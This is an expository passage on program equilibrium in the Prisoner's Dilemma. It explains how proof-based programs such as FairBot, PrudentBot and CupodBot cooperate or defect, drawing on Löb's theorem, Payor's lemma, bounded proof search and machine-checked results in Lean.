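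A model could also estimate the correlation for itself instead of being given a score. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that do this. These agents assign probabilities to whole "universes" that include themselves and any other agents, whereas an ordinary model of a learning agent treats the agent as separate from the world it predicts. Such an agent has to predict its own actions as well as everyone else's, so it can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence about a similar agent's decision.

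The agents start out favouring universes with short descriptions. A universe with two similar agents is shorter to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because part of the description serves for both. The agents therefore expect some similarity without being given a score. If the true universe is among those they consider, their play approaches what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts in the best way according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. A full embedded equilibrium also requires the agents to take the true similarities into account. A model that cooperates because of matching coin tosses may be acting sensibly given its mistaken beliefs about similarity.

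Meulemans and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to agents built on foundation models. The agents saw full records of their earlier games with each other, or of how each had played against the same scripted opponents. When they planned ahead optimally, they consistently settled on cooperation in simple social dilemmas.

Records of play are harder to fabricate than a single number and contain more information. A player can still exploit its partner if it can behave like the partner while the record is being compiled and then defect in the game that counts. To expose such a player, the record has to include situations in which the player would already have gained by defecting.

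## FairBot: cooperating on a proof that the opponent cooperates

A program that reads its opponent's source code doesn't have to rely on a record of past play. It can work out what the opponent will do in this very game, and cooperate only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. FairBot does this:

```
input: the opponent's source code
search for a proof that the opponent cooperates with this program
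if there is one:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

In an unpublished draft, Vladimir Slepnev first showed what happens when two such programs play each other, and Barasz and colleagues included the proof in their 2014 paper. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the program DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". FairBot has to refer to its own code, which it can do in much the same way as Howard's copy-only program.

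Suppose for now that FairBot can search through every proof, however long. No real program can do this, but the argument is much simpler without a limit.

### The apparent circle

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. Mutual cooperation would be consistent, because each program would have the proof it needs, but mutual defection seems just as consistent, because there would be no proof to find. A proof also seems to have to go on forever. Proving that player 2's program cooperates requires proving that it finds a proof that player 1's program cooperates, which depends on player 1's program finding a proof about player 2's, and so on.

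Both programs cooperate. Critch and colleagues put the question to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members over several talks. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, roughly 95% wrongly guessed that the search would fail and the program would defect.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. A proof in PA is a string of symbols in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a program can check it. PA is only about numbers, but it can express facts about programs and proofs, because one can encode any string as a number. "This program cooperates with that one" then becomes a statement about numbers, and so does "φ has a proof in PA", which logicians write as □φ.

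The argument relies on three facts:

- If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, because it can check the proof of φ.
- If φ has a proof and "φ implies ψ" has a proof, then ψ has a proof too, and PA can prove that this is so.
- PA proves □φ → □□φ. In words, if φ has a proof, then there is also a proof that φ has a proof.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Löb's theorem is surprising because □φ → φ seems much weaker than φ. It means only that φ is true if PA can prove it, and one might expect PA to prove this for any statement. But PA can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway. For example, let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that 0 = 1 has no proof in PA, which means that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, it could also prove 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent,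 which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids an infinite regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, then φ". Gödel's methods guarantee that PA can express such a sentence. Assuming that PA proves □φ → φ, the argument runs as follows:

1. If Ψ has a proof, then "Ψ has a proof" also has a proof. Put together, these give a proof of φ. So □Ψ → □φ.
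2. By assumption, □φ → φ. So □Ψ → φ.
3. This is exactly what Ψ states, so PA has now proved Ψ.
4. Since PA proves Ψ, it also proves □Ψ, and φ follows by step 2.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Barasz and colleagues give a one-line proof for identical FairBots, but they think a version that treats them as two different programs explains the cooperation better. Let A be the statement that player 1's FairBot cooperates with player 2's, and B the statement that player 2's cooperates with player 1's. PA can prove each of these lines:

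1. □A → B and □B → A. This is how the programs work. Player 2's program cooperates if there is a proof that player 1's does, and the other way round.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone who has a proof that both programs cooperate has a proof for each of them.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

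PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each program finds the proof it is looking for and does cooperate.

The same argument fails for mutual defection, although the two outcomes looked equally consistent. It would require PA to prove that if there is a proof that both programs defect, then they do defect. But FairBot defects only if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates. A proof that the opponent defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

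Two FairBots cooperate because each needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default. Critch and colleagues also study the reverse design, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, because the argument above now works for defection. This happens even though CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

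### What can differ between the programs

Line 1 is the only fact about the two programs that the proof uses. The programs can have different comments and variable names, or be in different programming languages, as long as PA can prove that each cooperates when there is a proof that the other does. One author can write "if there is a proof, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another "if there is no proof, defect, otherwise cooperate". The same difference in order would stop two copy-only programs from cooperating.

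Barasz and colleagues call FairBot a modal agent, meaning that its action depends only on whether certain statements about its opponent's behaviour are provable. They prove that every modal agent treats two opponents in the same way if PA proves that those opponents behave identically against everyone. The copy-only program is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with itself but not with a rewritten version that PA can prove equivalent.

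Critch and colleagues show that FairBot also cooperates with a different kind of program, which looks for a proof of the weaker statement that if it cooperates, its opponent will too.

The two programs can even use different proof systems. The argument still works if both systems include a common system that satisfies Löb's theorem, can prove line 1, and can prove that the other two systems include it. In Barasz and colleagues' most extreme example, one FairBot accepts proofs from PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other accepts proofs from PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. These systems contradict each other, but both accept every PA proof. Lines 1 to 5 therefore still work if □ means "has a proof in PA", and both programs find the resulting proof.

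A difference in proof systems can still matter when a third program is involved. The discussion of *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and no opponent can exploit it. But PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, cooperates with FairBot and defects against this program. *Comparing Payor & Löb* considers this kind of sensitivity a serious practical weakness. The choice between two proof systems shouldn't matter much if one is confident that both are reliable, but it can decide whether programs cooperate.

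### Cooperation that FairBot cannot prove

If FairBot cannot prove that a program will cooperate, it defects, even if the program would have cooperated. A small extra condition in the program can be enough to prevent the proof, as Barasz and colleagues show with a family of programs called WaitFairBot. The simplest member cooperates if PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. PA is consistent, but to prove that this program cooperates, FairBot would have to prove that consistency in PA, which is impossible. FairBot therefore defects, so WaitFairBot cannot find a proof that FairBot cooperates and defects too. Two copies of WaitFairBot defect against each other for the same reason.

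In practice, the obstacle is more likely to be that the opponent's program is hard to analyse. Critch and colleagues say FairBot rewards only "legible" cooperation, meaning cooperation it can verify. An opponent made of "spaghetti code" gets no cooperation in return for its own if FairBot cannot work out that it will cooperate. They see this as partly an advantage, because it gives people a reason to write programs that others can understand.

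A large neural network is an extreme case. If the network involves no randomness, its answer to a given input follows from a finite calculation, and a full record of that calculation proves the answer. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about simulation, which they regard as the counterpart of proof. So FairBot could in principle prove that such a network cooperates. But the record would have to cover every arithmetic operation in a network that may have billions of weights, and a much shorter proof would require some understanding of why the network cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues call the gap between their toy programs and large language models a main obstacle to applying the theory. They hope that interpretability research, which studies how networks compute their answers, will identify features that other programs could reason about.

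### Protection from exploitation

A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. If FairBot's proof system is sound, FairBot is never exploited, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate.

This also makes a pair of FairBots a program equilibrium. With G = 3, both players get 3. If player 1 submits a different program and player 2's FairBot still cooperates, the new program must be cooperating too, so player 1 gets 3 again. If player 2's FairBot defects, player 1 gets at most 1. The same reasoning works for every G above 1. Imitating FairBot's code doesn't help a defector, because the proof has to be about what the program does.

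The proof also has to show that the opponent cooperates with the program searching for the proof. Barasz and colleagues show why with JustBot, which contains a copy of FairBot's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. JustBot behaves exactly like FairBot against every modal agent. But someone could submit a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else. JustBot would prove that this program cooperates with FairBot, cooperate with it and get 0.

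The soundness of FairBot's proof system also matters. The FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent cooperates with an ordinary FairBot, but it is easy to exploit. An opponent that cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and otherwise defects will always defect, because PA does not prove 0 = 1. But this FairBot can use its false axiom to prove that PA proves 0 = 1, and hence that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets 0.

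FairBot also does worse than it could against CooperateBot, because it cooperates and gets 3 when defecting would get it 4. This doesn't lower its score against another FairBot, but Barasz and colleagues consider the defect serious enough that they designed PrudentBot to avoid it.

Two FairBots in this game always get 3 each. In games with several good outcomes, it is less clear what a program should try to prove. Barasz and colleagues note that natural versions of FairBot for such games leave the players with a bargaining problem that the proofs do not solve.

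All of this assumes that each program reads the code its opponent will actually run. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code one of the most artificial features of the setup. If a player could show one program and run another, a proof about the program shown would offer no protection. FairBots that only have beliefs about the opponent's code can also be exploited.

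### Real programs with a proof budget

A real FairBot has to stop searching at some point, so it considers only proofs of at most k characters and defects if none shows that the opponent cooperates. If k is too small, it defects against everyone, including CooperateBot. CupodBot cooperates by default, which is riskier. Critch and colleagues note that with a limit of ten characters, it cannot prove even that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates with DefectBot. They expect that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough for that proof.

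The protection from exploitation holds for every budget, because a shorter search cannot make a false statement provable. Cooperation is harder to guarantee, because the proof that two FairBots cooperate has to fit within the budget, and the statement it has to prove also depends on the budget.

Critch (2016) dealt with this problem by proving a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs. Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with budget k cooperate". Suppose the proof system can prove that, for every k above some number,

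if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k] is true.

Then the system can prove p[k] for every k above some second number. For two FairBots, f(k) is k. They satisfy the assumption because each would find any proof of at most k characters that the other cooperates.

The function f(k) can grow more slowly than k, but it must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of k, because a proof about a particular budget has to include that number, and the number of digits grows with the logarithm. A budget of a trillion takes only 40 binary digits. The proof eventually fits within the budget because a single proof of fixed length covers all large budgets, and applying it to a particular k adds a length that grows only with the number of digits in k. Once k is large enough, the total is less than k.

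Critch's theorem also requires a proof system that can describe any computable function, write numbers compactly and use abbreviations. The system must also be able to verify a proof with a second proof whose length is at most proportional to that of the first. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this last assumption with a weaker one that they could prove for a specific system, in which the second proof's length is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the first. This still suffices, because the proofs that need verifying are tiny compared with k.

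None of these results gives a number for "large enough". Lionel Levine lists finding one as an open problem in *Math for AI Safety* (2026). He asks how much longer the proof of the conclusion in Löb's theorem can be than the proof of the assumption. He suggests starting with two specific programs in a weak proof system and recording the smallest budget at which they cooperate. He also says to use a "repaired" version of Critch's cooperation argument to get an explicit threshold.

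Critch proved that programs with different code and different budgets cooperate if both budgets are large enough and each program reliably cooperates with opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify. But if one FairBot has a budget of ten characters and the other a trillion, both defect. The first finds no proof and defects, so the second cannot prove that the first cooperates.

Checking every possible string would take far too long, since even an alphabet of ten symbols gives 10^100 strings of 100 characters. However, the bounded theorem doesn't depend on the order in which a program tries the strings. Critch and colleagues observe that if both programs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they will cooperate within a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two FairBots with a sensible search method could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and ask how different the two could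 be before this stopped working. A ready-made proof will help less if the programs are allowed to differ more.

A good search order also helps less when there is no proof of cooperation to find. Against a program that defects, FairBot has to check every candidate proof within its budget before giving up, unless it also looks for a proof of defection and stops when it finds one.

### Programs that cooperate with some probability

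FairBot defects against an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time, because it cannot prove that the opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. With a large enough proof-search budget, two copies of this variant both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent.

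With q = 0.95 and G = 3, each player expects 2.9, and independent copies both cooperate about 90% of the time. This answers Oesterheld's question about the opponent that cooperates 95% of the time, but the cut-off is abrupt. The variant always defects against an opponent that cooperates 94% of the time, and that opponent gets only 0.06 on average. The variant is also no longer fully protected from exploitation, since when two copies play each other, one defects while the other cooperates in nearly 10% of games.

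### A shorter route through Payor's lemma

Critch and colleagues concede that the usual proof of Löb's theorem may be unsatisfying here, because the sentence Ψ is hard to relate to anything the programs do. A lemma by James Payor avoids Ψ. It states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, uses it to design programs for groups. Let x be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. Each program cooperates if it can prove □x → x, meaning that everyone will cooperate if there is a proof that everyone will. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* describes a group with this property as trustworthy. The programs are designed so that everyone cooperates if there is a proof that the group is trustworthy, which is the assumption in the lemma. The proof then takes six lines:

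1. x → (□x → x). If everyone cooperates, the group is trustworthy.
2. □x → □(□x → x). If there is a proof that everyone cooperates, there is a proof that the group is trustworthy.
3. □(□x → x) → x. If there is a proof that the group is trustworthy, everyone cooperates. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. By lines 2 and 3, the group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x → x). Line 4 has a proof, so there is a proof that the group is trustworthy.
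6. x. By lines 3 and 5, everyone cooperates.

The proof needs only the first two of the three facts about PA listed earlier. Critch estimates that the whole argument takes roughly 6 lines of logic, compared with 18 for one that proves Löb's theorem first. The members of the group can use different proof systems as long as each system extends PA. In that case, □x means that x has a proof in every member's system.

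In the two-player version of Payor's condition, a program cooperates if it can prove "if there is a proof that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". *Is there only one FairBot?* shows that this is equivalent to Slepnev's original condition for FairBot and to the one in Barasz and colleagues' paper. Payor's lemma therefore simplifies the argument for cooperation but doesn't produce a new kind of player, and proving the equivalence still takes logic as strong as Löb's theorem.

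In the discussion of Critch's post, readers pointed out that the statement in Payor's condition, "if there is a proof that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates", is also true when there is no proof that I cooperate. A program that could prove there was no such proof would therefore cooperate even with DefectBot. This cannot happen when proofs can be any length, because proving that something has no proof would amount to PA proving its own consistency. But PA can sometimes prove that a statement has no proof up to a certain length, so this argument does not cover a version with a proof budget.

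One suggestion in the same discussion is to have the program try increasingly long proofs. If it finds a suitable proof of i characters, a slightly longer one, of i + c characters, shows that the program itself cooperates. The program should therefore look for a proof of the statement "if there is a proof of at most i + c characters that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". By the time the program acts, there is such a proof of its own cooperation, so the statement cannot be true merely because no such proof exists. Critch separately sketched a bounded version of the lemma in reply to a reader, but had not worked out the proof lengths precisely.

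### Confidence instead of proof

Payor's lemma also raised hopes for programs that act on confidence instead of proof. Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilities because, as *Comparing Payor & Löb* explains, a reasoner can be confident that its belief about x is accurate and still think that x is very unlikely. Demski suggested in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) that Payor's lemma might carry over.

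Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to prove this. In Kumar's version, each program has its own confidence threshold, and the group cooperates when the evidence for cooperation exceeds all the thresholds. The argument relies on a logic that Paul Christiano and others developed in 2012, in which statements can refer to their own probabilities. Kumar assumed that a statement has probability 1 in this logic exactly when it has a proof.

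Demski replied that this assumption is false. The logic has to give probability 1 to the sentence "this sentence has a probability of less than 1". That makes the sentence false, and it has no proof. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing somewhat confused, but standing by some of its intuitions. In May 2026, the LessWrong page on *Payor's Lemma* still described a probabilistic version as only a possibility.

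The variant of FairBot with q = 0.95 avoids this problem because its proofs are certain and only the actions are random. No comparable theorem applies to a program that is uncertain whether its opponent will cooperate because it hasn't finished working out the answer.

### Machine-checked results and the match with CupodBot

It is easy to make mistakes about programs that reason about each other. Critch and colleagues set an "easy" exercise about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and say that it cooperates with CooperateBot. But Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough budget, it defects against every opponent. From a proof that it defects, the program could derive "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. It would then defect. Since a proof of its defection would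 make it defect, the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

Duclaux and colleagues therefore checked their results in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. Because Lean checks every step, readers don't have to trust the agents. They only need to check that ten basic definitions are right.

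The results include FairBot's cooperation with itself for large enough budgets and its defection against DefectBot at every budget. They also settle what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. Critch and colleagues had left this as an open problem, but conjectured that FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, which suggests that they take opposite actions. FairBot cannot be the one that cooperates, because then CupodBot would be exploiting it. But Critch and colleagues pointed out a gap in this argument. Swapping the actions in the programs does not swap them in the proof system, where proofs about one action might be easier to find than proofs about the other.

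Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by choosing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of PA with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, so swapping the two action symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The researchers also constructed the programs' names so that the swap turns FairBot's name into CupodBot's. If a proof referred to FairBot by a fixed code number instead, the swap would leave that number unchanged.

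The result then follows for two programs with the same budget. Suppose FairBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. Swapping the actions gives an equally long proof that FairBot defects against CupodBot. CupodBot would find this proof and defect, so FairBot would have proved something false, which is impossible if the proof system is sound. FairBot therefore finds no proof and defects.

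Now suppose CupodBot finds a proof that FairBot defects. The swapped proof shows that CupodBot cooperates. FairBot would find that proof and cooperate, which again contradicts soundness. CupodBot therefore finds no proof either, and cooperates. This holds at every budget, but only for proof systems with the right symmetry.

With large enough budgets and G = 3, the two designs get these payoffs:

| Opponent | FairBot gets | CupodBot gets |
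|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 0 |
| CupodBot | 4 | 1 |

FairBot gets a payoff of 4 against CupodBot, although it isn't designed to exploit its opponent. CupodBot cooperates only because its own proof search finds nothing. FairBot cannot prove within its budget that this search will fail, so it defects.

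## PrudentBot: refusing to cooperate with unconditional cooperators

FairBot only checks whether its opponent will cooperate, so it treats a program that cooperates with everyone in the same way as one that would retaliate. PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to improve on it, tells the two apart by also checking how the opponent treats DefectBot:

```
input: the opponent's source code
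search PA for a proof that the opponent cooperates with this program
search PA+1 for a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot
if both proofs exist:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom, which states that PA is consistent. The search in PA is the cooperation test, and the search in PA+1 is the DefectBot test. Suppose again that programs can search through proofs of any length. With G = 3, the results are:

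| Opponent | PrudentBot | Opponent's action | PrudentBot gets | Opponent gets | FairBot would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | defects | cooperates | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| DefectBot | defects | defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |

CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test because it cooperates with DefectBot, and a sound system cannot prove otherwise. DefectBot fails the cooperation test.

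FairBot passes the DefectBot test because PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot does. Two FairBots are in the same position, and Löb's theorem leads to mutual cooperation in both cases. PA can carry out this argument even though it is weaker than PA+1, because it only needs to confirm that the PA+1 proof exists. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason, since PA+1 can also prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

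Like FairBot, PrudentBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. Nobody can therefore exploit it, and two PrudentBots are a program equilibrium.

### Why the DefectBot test needs a stronger system

FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot finds no such proof.

PA can easily prove that DefectBot defects, but not that FairBot defects against it. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including "DefectBot cooperates", and FairBot would find that proof and cooperate. Proving that FairBot defects therefore amounts to proving that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. PA+1 has a short proof because it includes the assumption that PA is consistent. Since PA proves that DefectBot defects, it does not also prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot's search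 fails and it defects.

If PrudentBot ran both tests in PA, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies, and everyone would get 1.

Barasz and colleagues point out that using a stronger system than PA+1 for the DefectBot test would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it exploitable. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 adds the axiom that PA+2 is consistent, and so on. Consider a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. This FairBot cooperates with an ordinary FairBot, but PrudentBot cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot, because PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency. PrudentBot and this FairBot therefore both defect and get 1. If PrudentBot used PA+2 for the DefectBot test, both would cooperate.

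Whichever proof system PrudentBot uses, it defects against any FairBot that searches for proofs in the same system or a stronger one in the series, whereas FairBots cooperate with each other even when their systems differ. In the AXRP interview, Filan noted that it is hard for other programs to prove things about a program whose proof system is too strong, so programmers have to coordinate on which systems to use.

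### Why PrudentBot has to consult a third program

Barasz and colleagues found it a bit clunky that PrudentBot has to check how its opponent would act against DefectBot, which isn't in the game. But they proved that some check of this kind is necessary for modal agents, which are programs that act only on what is provable about their opponent's behaviour. A modal agent must check how its opponent would act against some third program if it is to both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

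To see why, take a modal agent X whose decision depends only on the match it is playing, and suppose that X and FairBot cooperate with each other.

1. FairBot cooperates only on a proof, so PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.
2. PA can check that proof and work out that FairBot will find it. So PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X.
3. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X too.
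4. X's action depends only on what PA can prove about whether its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot and CooperateBot look the same in this respect, so X cooperates with both.

Oesterheld still called the DefectBot test "hacky" in the interview, because it checks how the opponent treats DefectBot, while ideally a program would check whether its own defection would make the opponent defect. He and Filan considered a more direct design, which defects if it finds a proof of "if I defect, my opponent cooperates" and otherwise behaves like FairBot. This program exploits CooperateBot, and at first they thought it might also cooperate with itself. Oesterheld then suspected that incompleteness would prevent this, because each copy has to prove that the other's search for such a proof fails.

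The simplest version fails. Two copies always do the same thing, so "if I defect, my opponent cooperates" is true only if both cooperate. The copies therefore defect whether or not they find a proof that both cooperate. Running the FairBot part in PA+1 solves this, because PA+1 can prove that the search for a reason to defect finds nothing. But the theorem also applies to programs that reason about their own actions, so even the repaired version and FairBot defect against each other.

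### Opponents that punish PrudentBot

The DefectBot test can be wrong in both directions. An opponent that cooperates with everything except the exact text of DefectBot passes both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 3, although it could safely have defected and got 4. Another opponent might behave like FairBot except that it cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against it, the opponent finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, and each gets 1. If FairBot had played this opponent instead, each would have got 3.

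Defecting against CooperateBot lowers PrudentBot's score against some other opponents. TitForTatBot, which Duclaux and colleagues study, runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so FairBot and TitForTatBot cooperate with each other and get 3 each. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so PrudentBot and TitForTatBot defect against each other and get 1 each.

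No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues therefore asked whether PrudentBot might be optimal among modal agents in some weaker sense, but found several obstacles.

Modal agents can reward or punish arbitrary behaviour. If two modal agents treat some modal agent differently, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. The paper's example is TrollBot, which cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot and CooperateBot get 3 each against each other, while TrollBot and PrudentBot get 1 each.

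Modal agents also cannot always tell opponents apart when doing so would raise their score. A program that cooperated with FairBot and defected against JustBot, an exploitable imitation of FairBot, would score 3 against the first and 4 against the second. But no modal agent can treat the two differently, because they behave identically towards all modal agents.

Modal agents also have limited foresight. The WaitFairBots are a series of programs, and the Kth works like the simplest one but uses PA+K instead of PA. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with all WaitFairBots beyond some value of K.

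Barasz and colleagues did not rule out a useful definition of optimality. They considered PrudentBot "good enough" against the modal agents it was likely to meet, since nobody should expect a TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally. TitForTatBot is harder to dismiss, because its rule is simple and sensible, and an author who wanted to protect unconditional cooperators might well choose it.

### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

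PrudentBot gains 1 by exploiting CooperateBot, which loses 3. This can look like a flaw in PrudentBot, because CooperateBot never exploits anyone.

Barasz and colleagues think this reaction comes from imagining CooperateBot as a person. In their example, someone with a cold has to decide whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. One can model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, but nobody would infect their friends to reward a virus. Many things in the world would count as CooperateBots in this way, and a program that cooperated with all of them would give up a great deal for nothing. The case would be different if the virus could predict and respond to its host's behaviour. It would also be different if the host cared about the virus, because the payoffs would then no longer form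 a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Critch and colleagues also suggest that PrudentBots could drive out CooperateBots, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. Suppose a fraction c of a population is CooperateBots and the rest are FairBots. Everyone gets 3, so nothing stops CooperateBots from becoming more common by chance. A DefectBot that joins them gets 4 from each CooperateBot and 1 from each FairBot, or 1 + 3c on average. This is more than 3 when c is over two thirds.

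If the FairBots are replaced by PrudentBots, the PrudentBots average 3 + c, CooperateBots average 3c and a DefectBot still averages 1 + 3c. PrudentBots do better than both whenever c is less than 1, so CooperateBots become rarer and defectors have fewer of them to exploit.

It is less clear whether the PrudentBots would last. Once the CooperateBots are gone, FairBots do as well as PrudentBots, and slightly better if each proof search reduces a program's payoff, since PrudentBot has to run two. FairBots could then take over and CooperateBots could return. Critch and colleagues propose studying these dynamics with a penalty for searching.

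PrudentBot may not be needed to eliminate defectors either. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs that included FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot but not PrudentBot. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and CooperateBot survived in 962 of them. But no new programs were added during the simulations, so they did not test whether new defectors could exploit the surviving CooperateBots.

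The case against exploiting CooperateBot is that someone may have submitted it for a reason. Oesterheld describes a player who chooses at random between CooperateBot and a program, such as TitForTatBot, that checks how the opponent treats CooperateBot. Suppose this player submits TitForTatBot with probability q and CooperateBot otherwise. FairBot gets 3 against either program. PrudentBot gets 4 against CooperateBot and 1 against TitForTatBot, or 4 − 3q on average, so it does worse than FairBot if q is above one third. This is the 1/G condition again, except that the player randomises instead of the program.

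An opponent could still get more than 3 by cooperating with CooperateBot and defecting against TitForTatBot. Oesterheld's player therefore also sometimes submits a program that checks how the opponent treats TitForTatBot, sometimes another that checks how the opponent treats that checking program, and so on. A program that meets CooperateBot in this setting has to consider that one of the other programs may be simulating it.

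Filan objected that most things in the world are not agents, and that a program shouldn't have to cooperate with a water bottle in case somebody is testing it. Oesterheld answered that this depends on what one believes about the opponent. Nobody is likely to simulate how a program treats a water bottle, but an expert on program equilibrium who submits CooperateBot probably has an ulterior motive. In an ordinary tournament, he would mostly try to exploit such programs. He guessed that perhaps 30% of entries do nothing useful, while very few use a scheme like the one above.

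A program could first judge whether its opponent was designed strategically, and exploit it only if it wasn't. Filan worried that different authors would write this check differently and that some would get it wrong. The check would also make the program harder to prove things about, and two proof-based programs would have to prove that they judge the situation consistently.

### With a proof budget, a failed search is hard to prove

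Barasz and colleagues said that all their results carry over to programs with limited searches, given the right parameters. Critch and colleagues were less sure, and listed whether a version of PrudentBot with limited computation exists as an open question (their Open Problem 9).

Duclaux and colleagues wrote such a version, which runs both tests with the same proof budget k. All programs in their framework search the same proof system, so PrudentBot can use a larger budget but not a stronger system.

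When a search with budget k fails, the system can always prove that it fails, because there are only finitely many candidate proofs to check. But this proof may be longer than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that it sometimes must be longer. Their example is a program that searches for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It cannot find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false, so it defects. If a proof of at most k symbols showed that the search fails and that the program therefore defects, the search would find that proof and succeed. Any such proof must therefore be longer than k symbols.

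The same difficulty arises when FairBot plays CupodTrollBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. FairBot is not CupodBot, so CupodTrollBot finds no proof and cooperates, whatever its budget. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same budget, fails. Both then get 3; otherwise FairBot defects and gets 4, and CupodTrollBot gets 0.

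Nobody knows which of these happens. If FairBot found its proof, a few more lines would turn it into a proof, of about k symbols, that the system contains no contradiction of about k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues use the name "bounded consistency problem" for the question of whether such a short proof exists. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proving there is no contradiction of up to n symbols takes at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0. This lower bound leaves open whether a proof of about n symbols is possible.

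PrudentBot depends on proofs of the same kind, because FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot only when a search fails. Open Problem 9 therefore has only a partial answer. The program exists, but it is unknown whether it cooperates with FairBot or with itself. For large enough budgets and G = 3, it gets these payoffs:

| Opponent | If the proofs of failure fit the budget | If they do not |
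|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 4 | 4 |
| TitForTatBot | 1 | 1 |
| CupodBot | 1 | 4 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 |

If the proofs do not fit, this PrudentBot defects against all 14 programs that Duclaux and colleagues tested it with, including itself. Two FairBots avoid this problem because neither has to prove that a search fails.

One remedy is to give the DefectBot test a much larger budget than the cooperation test, enough to check every candidate proof the opponent could find. This check would be extremely long, and even longer against an opponent with a larger budget.

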